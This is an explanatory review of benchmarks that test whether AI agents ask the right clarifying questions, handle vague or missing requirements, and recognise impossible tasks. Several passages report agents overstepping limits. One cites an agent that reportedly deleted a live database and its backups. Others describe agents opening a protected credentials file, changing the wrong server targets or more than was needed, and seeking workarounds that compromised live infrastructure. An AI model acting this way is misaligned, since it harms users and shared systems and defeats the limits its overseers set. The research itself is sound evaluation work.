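An agent can recognise that a request is incomplete without knowing which question to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the choice of question separately, using problems in which exactly one missing fact decides the answer. The model reads the problem and a list of possible questions, then picks one to ask.

In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. The problem gives the number she ate, so the model should ask how many she started with. The logic problems take more steps. Suppose Alice is stubborn if she is both jittery and strange, and strange if she is stubborn. To find out whether she is stubborn, given that she is jittery, the model should ask whether she is strange. If she is, the first rule makes her stubborn, and if she isn't, the second rule means she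 cannot be. Real items average about 38 properties and 48 rules, so the model has to trace the rules back from the property it must determine to one it can ask about. In the planning problems, the model is given only part of how some blocks are stacked, and needs at most one more fact to find the shortest way to rearrange them.

The best models of the time chose correctly on more than 90% of the maths problems. The highest score was 50% on logic, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and 47% on planning, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

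To check whether the models could not do the reasoning, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model solved when given the missing fact. This raised Gemini's planning score to 54%. Gemini's logic score did not change, because it had solved every logic problem and the filter removed none. It still picked the right question only 37% of the time. But the logic filter was lenient, because the complete problems had yes-or-no answers and a model needed to get only one version of each problem right, so it could often pass by guessing. Even Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, passed on 96% of the logic problems.

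In newer results from Zitnik Lab, Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic problem when it had all the facts. When it knew that exactly one fact was missing, it named the right one only 47% of the time.

Noticing that information is missing and choosing what to ask also turned out to be largely separate abilities. Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to reply "not sure" if a problem was incomplete. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but three leading models gave that reply in fewer than 5% of cases. The rank correlation between how well a model detected incomplete problems and how well it chose questions was only 0.09 on logic and 0.11 on planning.

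### When several facts are missing

Each QuestBench problem ends after the model asks one question. Zitnik Lab released a successor, MT-InfoSeek, in August 2026. It contains 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, many of which require several facts. The model usually asks for one fact at a time and decides after each answer whether to continue.

A model often can't tell in advance how many questions it will need to ask. Suppose it has to identify an animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, then whether it lays eggs, then whether it has feathers. If the animal is a shark, the first answer is enough, but if it is a penguin, the model needs all three. After each answer, the model has to check whether all the remaining possibilities lead to the same conclusion.

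Zitnik Lab first had models estimate how many facts were missing from a logic problem. The models called an incomplete problem complete less than 1% of the time, but they often got the number of missing facts wrong. GPT-5 was right on 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

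Knowing how many facts were missing helped only a little in naming them. With two missing, Gemini 3 Flash named exactly the right pair in 22% of problems when it wasn't told how many to choose, and in 35% when it was. Working out which facts the answer depended on was harder than working out how many were missing.

The results looked different when models could ask questions and receive answers:

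| Model | Obtained enough information, one fact missing | Obtained enough information, three facts missing | Kept asking after it had enough, three missing | Average questions, three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% | 81.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 3.2 |

GPT-5 led more because it kept asking questions than because it chose them well. When it had to name a single missing fact without being told how many were missing, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini tended to stop too early when more than one fact was missing. The test favours persistence because the instructions told every model that the initial facts were insufficient, and questions carried no penalty. A real user would have answered at least one unnecessary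 question in about four out of five of GPT-5's conversations.

Scoring only the final answers would have hidden much of this difference. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in 67.5% of cases but had enough information in only 40.5%. The answers were yes or no, so the extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

The order reversed on problems about gene networks. When four facts were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained enough information to predict the network's final state in 91% of cases and GPT-5 in 63%. Models could ask ten questions, and many of these problems had fewer than ten genes to ask about, so GPT-5 could often have succeeded by asking about every gene. A model that asks too much on one kind of task may therefore stop too soon on another.

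A poor first question made little difference to how often most models obtained enough information. Zitnik Lab compared logic conversations in which the first question was useful with ones in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the success rates in the two groups were within five percentage points of each other.

A model's reasoning before its first question was more informative. The researchers measured what share of the facts it considered asking about were ones it needed. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share was associated with about 70% higher odds of eventually obtaining enough information. A general remark that something was missing had almost no relationship with success.

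The order of questions can matter too. In the medical problems, which follow published guidelines, the next examination depends on whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Models reached the right recommendation more often when they asked questions in the guideline's order, even among conversations where they eventually asked everything necessary.

Models also often did better when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. An agent that puts all its questions in one message to spare a busy user can't use the first answer to choose the second question.

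### Facts that change the plan

In MT-InfoSeek, a fact is either necessary for the answer or not. In practical planning, many true facts sound relevant but make no difference to what the agent should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) presents Ask2Decide, which tests whether agents can identify the facts that matter. Its 43 tasks cover areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a request and a set of records, and an operator, played by a person or a language model, has information that is missing from the records or corrects them.

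In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Many tasks include facts like this second one. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking whether there are any other constraints.

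A solver scores every plan from 0, for the best possible, to 1, for a plan that nobody can carry out or that is at least twice as costly as the best. It then uses minimax regret to measure how much each hidden fact h matters:

Regret(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

The regret is zero when the same plan is best in both cases. A fact can therefore lower the best possible result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

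How much a fact matters also depends on what the agent already knows. In the rides task, the deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, and 0.007 if it knows everything else. By contrast, a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes has no effect on the best plan on its own, but has a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent that ranks its questions at the start and never revises the list would not ask about this rule.

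Four models attempted all 43 tasks with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Learned facts that mattered | Learned look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so missing information caused most of the failures. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't, a weak preference for the useful ones. Each model attempted each task only once, and the margins of error overlap. The preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions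 per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar-looking ones.

The test may understate the models' judgement, because it labels each fact by its actual effect on the plan. Before asking, the agent does not know that vehicle 2 has until 10:40. A 9:00 deadline might have required different routes, so the question could have been sensible even though the answer made no difference. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should judge a question by all the answers it might receive. The failure rates of the first plans are stronger evidence that the models missed things they needed to know, because they don't depend on these labels.

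### What people leave out of their replies

Nineteen people also played the operator, in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They had notes listing the hidden facts and could see whether a proposed plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated operator with ordinary instructions did so in 7% of its replies. People's replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters compared with the simulated operator's 35, not counting spaces and punctuation.

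When a user says only "that won't work", the agent has to work out what to ask next. The ordinary simulated operator usually supplies the correction without being asked, so a test can reward an agent for proposing a plan and waiting for someone to fix it. The researchers therefore used the human sessions to build a second simulated operator, which withheld the correcting fact in 48% of the replies that rejected a plan. They compared the four models using this second operator.

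The omissions had little visible effect on the agent's final plans. After at most two revisions, the plan was still impossible to carry out in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% of sessions with the ordinary simulated operator. Even a bare rejection shows the agent that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked hardly any questions, but the share of its plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 98% to 58% after feedback.

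Final results are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions. *From Questions to Decisions* uses the first plan to score the agent's questioning and the last plan to measure how well it recovers. For tasks that are hard to reverse, like the shirt return, the first plan also matters most to the user.

### Preferences that a user hints at

The operators in Ask2Decide know the relevant facts and can state them, but people choosing something for themselves are often less clear. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates travellers who reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say only that they keep a tight schedule and want to spend little time in transit. The agent can learn a preference by asking about the right subject. If it makes no progress for several turns, the simulated traveller volunteers one.

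The models, all from 2025 or earlier, gave answers that matched everything the traveller wanted only about 20% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the largest share of preferences by asking (26%), but GPT-4o had the highest overall score. Models that learned what the traveller wanted did not always choose a suitable booking, and allowing longer conversations did not reliably help.

In another version of the test, agents could submit several options for each booking and receive credit for the best. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because its options covered more possibilities, even though the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. A person can also use a shortlist, but then has to make the choice they wanted the agent to make.

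### Preferences that are flexible, impossible or not yet formed

The travellers in UserBench know from the start what they want. *ACCORD* (August 2026) adds users who would compromise, who want something unavailable, or who discover a preference only during the conversation. It has 100 shopping scenarios, with an average of about five preferences each, and 100 travel scenarios, with an average of about 11.

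In one scenario, a user who has recently switched to a plant-based diet wants protein powder. The table uses that user's preferences as examples and gives the average scores of two models from 2025, where 1 means that the purchase or booking met every preference of that type:

| Type of preference | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
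|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated but firm | Must be dairy-free | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | Would rather avoid genetically modified ingredients | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | Wants strawberry, which is unavailable, and would accept vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Not yet formed | Wants the 19-serving pack once the agent mentions it | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

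Each of the five models tested met every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios. With standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, meeting every preference in 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios.

Direct questions cannot reveal a preference that the user has not formed. *ACCORD* gives the example of someone buying running shoes who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates. If the agent asks whether they have any other requirements, they can honestly say no. They realise they want the plates only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. To find such preferences, an agent has to show the user options that differ in ways they may not have considered, and watch how they react. The agent therefore has to search before the conversation ends, because it can't describe a feature it has not found.

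The simulated users make this harder than many real shoppers would, because they reveal a new preference only if the agent mentions the exact feature, and they deflect general questions. A real shopper looking at a product page might notice the pack size without help. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 preferences of this type, so those scores are less certain than the others.

*ACCORD* concludes that models handle unstated preferences well and have the most trouble with preferences that form later. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because the scores measure whether the result suited the user, not whether the agent asked. DeepSeek V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed shopping runs, but its purchases still met 71% of the unstated firm requirements on average, presumably because many products were suitable by default.

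Scores for flexible preferences are also high partly because agents get partial credit for the ones they miss. In travel, a missed preference earned between 0.3 and 0.7. If the average was 0.5, Claude's score of 0.93 means it met about 86% of flexible preferences, slightly below the 88% it managed for firm requirements.

The second conclusion holds in shopping but not throughout travel, where Claude and DeepSeek V3.2 both did worse on unachievable preferences. These require a repair, in which the agent must report the problem before the simulated user mentions an acceptable alternative. In one travel scenario, the user wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 but would pay up to $200. The travel options also include decoys that meet every other preference but not the alternative, so that an agent can't find the right booking by matching everything else.

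### Telling the agent to consider its uncertainty

*ACCORD* also tested instructions that made the agent state, before each step, whether it had any unresolved doubt about the user's preferences that it should raise. This should help if agents fail mainly because they forget to consider asking.

The new instructions didn't help consistently. The combined score, which counts an unfinished task as zero, changed by less than 0.03 in either direction for the GPT and Claude models. Weaker models did much worse with the new instructions. DeepSeek V3.2 completed every travel scenario with the standard instructions but only 57% with the new ones, because it used up its message allowance on questions. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96% to 23%.

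GPT-5.1 improved from 0.18 to 0.30 on preferences that form later in shopping, but the test included so few of these that the gain amounts to about four more preferences met.

*ACCORD* reports that the instructions generally didn't change how agents behaved, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an exception. In travel, it sent the user 7.5 messages per scenario instead of 4.5, but its score for each of the four types of preference changed by less than 0.01.

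## What happens when agents guess

A wrong guess can leave a task unfinished, waste effort on the wrong files, or produce finished work that breaks a rule. To find out which gaps cause which damage, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and compiling a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. The other six removed one kind of information or made it ambiguous:

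- the goal, meaning the result the user wants;
- the context, such as which files or sources to use;
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may open or change.

For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not the task.

In October 2026 the researchers reported results for five models in four harnesses, with three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied if an agent asked a question. Programs checked separately whether the agent had completed the original task and whether it had followed the original rules, including any that the request no longer stated. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

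| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
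| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints left completion almost unchanged but cut compliance by 73.0 points. Agents used the most tokens when the context was unclear, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

Unclear context also cut completion by 51.3 points, nearly as much as unclear goals did, so the pattern is less neat than those averages suggest. Not every incomplete run was a bad guess. When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in 32% of runs, and most of those runs failed because no answer came. An agent also failed if it answered the ambiguous request with a sensible summary instead of a line count.

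Guessing also made results less consistent. When the request was complete, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 85.0% of tasks and in all three on 67.0%. When the goal was ambiguous, they succeeded at least once on 39.7% of tasks and all three times on 10.8%, so a user who got the right result once could not count on getting it again.

The two models with the highest success rates on the complete versions of the requests had the lowest on the incomplete versions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 84% to 17.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from about 82% to 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest success rate on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

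### Breaking rules that nobody stated

When the constraints were missing, every run that completed its task also broke one of the original rules. In one task, the agent had to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The user would see a suitable result but no sign that the agent had also opened a file of protected credentials.

An agent probably does not deserve to fail for opening the "validation packet" when the meeting task's constraints are missing. The complete version of the task forbids opening the packet, and the tool's description warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is therefore doing what the request suggests. The score measures the harm to the user but is weak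 evidence about the agent's judgement.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing programming benchmarks, offers one way to decide whether an unstated requirement is fair. It treats a requirement as inferable if most models meet it without being told. The missing constraints in AM-Bench fail this test, since no model completed a task without breaking one. They may still be inferable, because models may recognise a requirement but skip it if their training didn't reward meeting it.

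Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) chose the unstated requirements in *Implicit Intelligence* more carefully. Two experts checked that each was a common expectation and that an agent could discover it by looking around. In one scenario, two colleagues want to share a pair of earbuds to listen to a podcast, so the agent should switch on mono audio to let both hear everything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so agents probably do better on everyday requests. Still, agents often miss unstated requirements even when it is fair to expect them to notice.

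In AM-Bench, the versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test than those with missing ones. The meeting request still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", although the tool descriptions misleadingly present the packet as part of submitting the work. Agents complied in 46.6% of these runs, so they could sometimes work out what the rule covered. Compliance fell by 52 points on these versions alone, instead of 73.

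### What answers could have recovered

Since nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question kept their actual result:

Estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate in the three matching runs with complete information.

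| Version | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimate optimistically assumes that one question recovers everything the request left out, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, even GPT-5.2, which asked a question in nearly every tool-use run, regained only part of the success it had lost. The estimate also leaves out the user's time and any rules the agent broke before asking.

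In another way the estimate is low, because it counts only the questions that agents asked. Agents hardly ever asked when constraints were missing. If they had asked in every such run, the same formula would put success at 76.5% instead of 3.2%. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint can carry on to the end, whereas one without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask.

### Missing details and vague ones

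For all three kinds of information in AM-Bench, agents succeeded less often when the information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found the opposite with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. It completed 29.6% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when details were deleted, but only 19.2% when they were replaced with vague wording. In one spreadsheet task, the original instruction was to colour the header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code. The vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue", and the version with details deleted asked for a new colour without naming one.

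Pu and colleagues left out the same details each time and changed only the wording. In AM-Bench, however, requests with missing context can also contain less information than those with ambiguous context. For instance, the ambiguous version of the sales-report request names the tool for submitting the report, but the version with missing context doesn't.

Scoring also affects the results, because an agent that stops to ask in AM-Bench gets no answer and usually fails. Once the estimate gives credit for questions, agents succeed more often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones (36.6% against 31.6%), because they asked about missing goals more than twice as often. This supports Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice a missing detail more easily than a vague one. Their own success rates can't show this, because the agents in that comparison had nobody to ask.

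Constraints are an exception. Agents asked slightly less often when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, presumably because a request without one looks complete. A user who can specify only some details should therefore state the constraints, since the agent is unlikely to ask about them.

### Changing the wrong thing

Guesses are especially dangerous in server administration, where one command can delete data that many people rely on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

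The UnderSpecBench test has 69 administrative tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. Agents could act without anyone's approval. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong target or changed more than necessary, for example by using too broad a command.

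An imprecise target did the most damage:

| Outcome | Target named exactly | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% of runs | 59.5% of runs |
| Did only what the user intended | 67.9% of runs with an action | 8.6% of runs with an action |
| Changed the wrong target | 9.6% of runs with an action | 75.1% of runs with an action |
| Went beyond the necessary scope | 31.4% of runs with an action | 87.0% of runs with an action |

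Much of the drop in accuracy was inevitable, because a phrase such as "the old one" matched several objects and most guesses would be wrong. The agents could have chosen not to guess, but they did so only slightly more often when the target was vague. As a result, they changed the wrong thing in about 45% of all runs with the vaguest targets, compared with about 7% when the request named the target exactly.

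Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the danger increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent facing several possible targets has an obvious question to ask, while danger doesn't show that any fact is missing, so the agent needs to ask for confirmation instead.

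How often agents exceeded the necessary scope depended more on the type of system than on the warnings in the request. They did so 60% and 77% of the time on the two kinds of task that involved running services and infrastructure, and no more than 38% of the time on the others. Changing a shared traffic rule can affect every service that uses it, even if the user named only one.

Agents changed the wrong target or exceeded the scope in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The higher figures in the paper's summary, 55.8–67.8%, cover only runs in which the agent acted. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, and stronger models may be more careful.

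### Faulty requests

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests agents on requests that may be wrong as well as incomplete. It adds one of four faults to a request: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or incorrect value, or ambiguous wording. The test covers 200 operating-system and database tasks and 150 tasks that use online services.

When seven models had to work without asking questions, each kind of fault in the request cut their success on the system and database tasks by 41–50% on average, compared with correct requests. The benefit of asking varied more between kinds of fault. Being able to ask raised success by about 20 points for faulty values, 15 for ambiguous wording, and nine for unclear goals and false assumptions. A missing value is probably the easiest to repair because the user can supply it in one reply.

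Agents sometimes noticed a problem with a request and went ahead anyway. In one database task, the user wanted a "sensible" value copied between rows that were "adequately related". A DeepSeek model remarked that this was ambiguous, then updated the database, treating two rows as related because they showed the same number of games played. It could not ask the user questions in that run, but it could have left the data unchanged.

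Bao and colleagues report that when requests contained false assumptions or faulty values, agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases. When the goal was unclear, agents avoided risky actions, or asked first, in nearly 60% of cases.

When models had the chance to ask questions, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 used online services about as well as before, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 40–64%, depending on the fault, to 2–5%, and Llama 4 fell from 54–68% to 2–7%. These detailed results contradict the researchers' statement that the chance to ask made every model worse. Some models stopped writing tool calls in the required format once they could write questions, and some gave up after a technical error. The large drops are therefore better evidence that the question feature was badly integrated than that asking is harmful.

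### How the harness affects asking

The share of runs in which agents asked a question in AM-Bench depended on both the model and the harness. The table gives the average over the six incomplete versions:

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |
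| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |

Huang and colleagues found that question rates varied more between harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points). This was almost entirely due to NullClaw, where agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Without NullClaw, rates varied less between harnesses (0.9 points) than between models (2.7 points). NullClaw's effect was large for the DeepSeek and GLM models but small or absent for the GPT models.

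The experiment doesn't show why agents asked so many questions in NullClaw. NullClaw ran with memory switched off and limits on which commands agents could use, so they may have gotten stuck more often. Agents asked more questions in NullClaw even when the request was complete, so some of the extra questions weren't about missing information.

Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that whether an agent asks depends mainly on the model. In the OpenCode harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%. Haiku's rate rose only to 44.5% in Claude Code. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, 31.8% against 10.5%. In OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini more often stopped after describing a plan or a trial run, and the user had to work out what it needed.

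Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex encourages questions by giving the model a dedicated tool for asking them, though they did not test this by removing the tool. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in a non-interactive mode, where their agents asked few questions. The two studies also used different tasks and models, but the contrast suggests that a harness's settings may matter as much as the choice of harness.

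No harness suited every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

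## Recognising that a task cannot be done

Some tasks are impossible even if the user answers every question an agent could ask. The agent has to recognise this from evidence, and where and when that evidence appears depends on why the task is impossible.

### Causes and the evidence for them

Several tests of agents on websites and desktop computers include impossible tasks on purpose. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote requests that fail because a website lacks some information or function, or because the user lacks permission. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, collected requests from real users for software features that no longer existed or never had. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WindowsWorld*, used invalid web addresses, missing files and pages that require a login. Most such obstacles fall into four groups:

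| Cause | Example | Evidence | When the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or permission | A payment task with no payment tool, or a page that needs a login | The list of tools, or an access error | Before starting for a tool, often only on trying for a permission |
| Missing object | A file that isn't there, or a phone number the shop's website doesn't give | A complete search of the places where it could be | After looking |
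| Conflicting constraints | A rent limit and a commute limit that no apartment meets | A check of every option against every limit | Once the agent has all the options |
| False premise | A request to use a feature the program never had | Documentation, a record or a screen that contradicts the request | On reaching that evidence |

The groups overlap, since a user who asks for a missing file also wrongly assumes that it exists. Sorting by cause is still useful because it shows where the agent should look. An agent can read its list of tools before the first step, but it can't know that a shirt is out of stock until it opens the shop's records. When constraints conflict, it has to check all the options before it can conclude that none meets every constraint and look for the smallest change to the request that would make it possible.

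A company's rules can also forbid an agent from doing a task. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the correct response in many of τ²-bench's customer-service tasks is to refuse the request. The agent has the rules from the start, but it may need to look up the customer's booking to see whether one applies.

Sometimes the harness could give the agent evidence that an action is impossible but doesn't. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a phone agent that tried to tap item 70 on a screen with only 66 detected items, which caused a program error. If the harness had checked that the item existed, the agent would have learned what was wrong.

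### Why a failed search proves little

People also mistake difficult tasks for impossible ones. When seven college students tried 230 web tasks for *VisualWebArena* (2024), they completed 88.7%. Many of their failures were on tasks that required an exhaustive search, such as finding the comments on a particular image. The students often searched for five to ten minutes, then gave up because they assumed the task was impossible.

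An agent's failure at a task is evidence, though not proof, that the task is impossible, and the evidence is stronger if the agent rarely fails at possible tasks. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, and an agent fails half of the possible ones. Out of 100 tasks, it will fail the 10 impossible ones and 45 possible ones, so the chance that a failed task was impossible is only 18%. If the agent failed just a tenth of the possible tasks, the chance would be 53%.

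A search that covers everything gives better evidence that a task cannot be done. If a shop's complete stock list includes no larger shirts, the shop has none at that moment, whereas three unsuccessful searches of its website might only mean that the agent used the wrong words. An agent that reports a task as impossible should therefore distinguish "the shop has none" from "I couldn't find any".

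In *CURA* (2026), a system that monitors agents operating a computer, the planning model must flag a task that seems impossible but still write a best-effort plan. A second model then tries the plan and confirms that the task is impossible only if the attempt cannot succeed. This is sensible when trying is harmless, but not when the plan begins with a step that is hard to undo, such as cancelling a flight.

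### Making possible tasks impossible

The same uncertainty affects researchers who build tests, because they have to be sure that their impossible tasks have no solution. *ToolBeHonest*, a test from 2024, relied on experts to inspect each task and label what was missing. Cheng and colleagues, whose payment example came up earlier, released a mostly automatic method called FeasiGen in May 2026. It works as follows:

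1. Take tasks from four existing tests in which the agent has a fixed list of tools.
2. Run GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on each task and keep the successful runs.
3. Find the tools that every successful run used.
4. Remove those tools from the list.
5. Have people check a sample of the results.

The critical tools are those that all three models used in their successful runs. An agent is left with all its original tools except these.

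A tool used in all three successful runs may still be replaceable, since all three models may have overlooked another route. Two annotators therefore checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks to see whether any remaining tool could do the job. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, the agent still had a substitute. For example, removing a dictionary tool made little difference when an encyclopaedia and a search engine were still available. In two more, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up.

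Cheng and colleagues write that they kept only tasks that all the models had completed, which seems hard to reconcile with the published figures. GPT-5.5 completed 32 (19.4%) of the 165 original τ-bench tasks, yet the new test has 107 impossible tasks from τ-bench. Perhaps some tasks produced several versions, or the models did better in the runs used to build the test. Annotators checked the finished tasks, so the discrepancy matters more for understanding how the method works than for whether its tasks are impossible.

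### How often agents continued

The main measure is the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent continued. The instructions made stopping easy by telling each model to assess before starting whether it could complete the task with its tools, and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if it couldn't. They also forbade workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The table shows six of the nine models, and the averages weight the four source tests equally.

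| Model | False continue rate, average | False continue rate, τ-bench tasks | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
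| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that τ-bench was harder because its tasks involve longer chains of tool calls and a conversation with a customer. An agent can often complete the first few steps of such a task normally, so the missing tool is harder to notice.

Agents used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped, depending on the model. But the averages for continuing and stopping come from different tasks, and agents may have stopped mostly on the simpler ones, so stopping on the others might save less.

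Agents that don't recognise an impossible task can do more harm than wasting tokens. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a reported case in which agents received tasks that were impossible under their configuration. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem, and compromised the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

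Some of the continuations in FeasiGen were less clearly bad. A reply counted as continuing unless it said "STOP" or something equivalent, even if the model used no tools. This especially affected some large models. Qwen3.5-397B continued more often with its reasoning mode on (44.7% of tasks) than with it off (40.0%), partly because it suggested outside services the user could try. Llama 3.1 405B, which continued more often than the 70B version, tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions. These replies broke the instructions, but some users would have found them more useful than "STOP". For two smaller Qwen models, reasoning lowered the continuation rate by 14.6 percentage points each.

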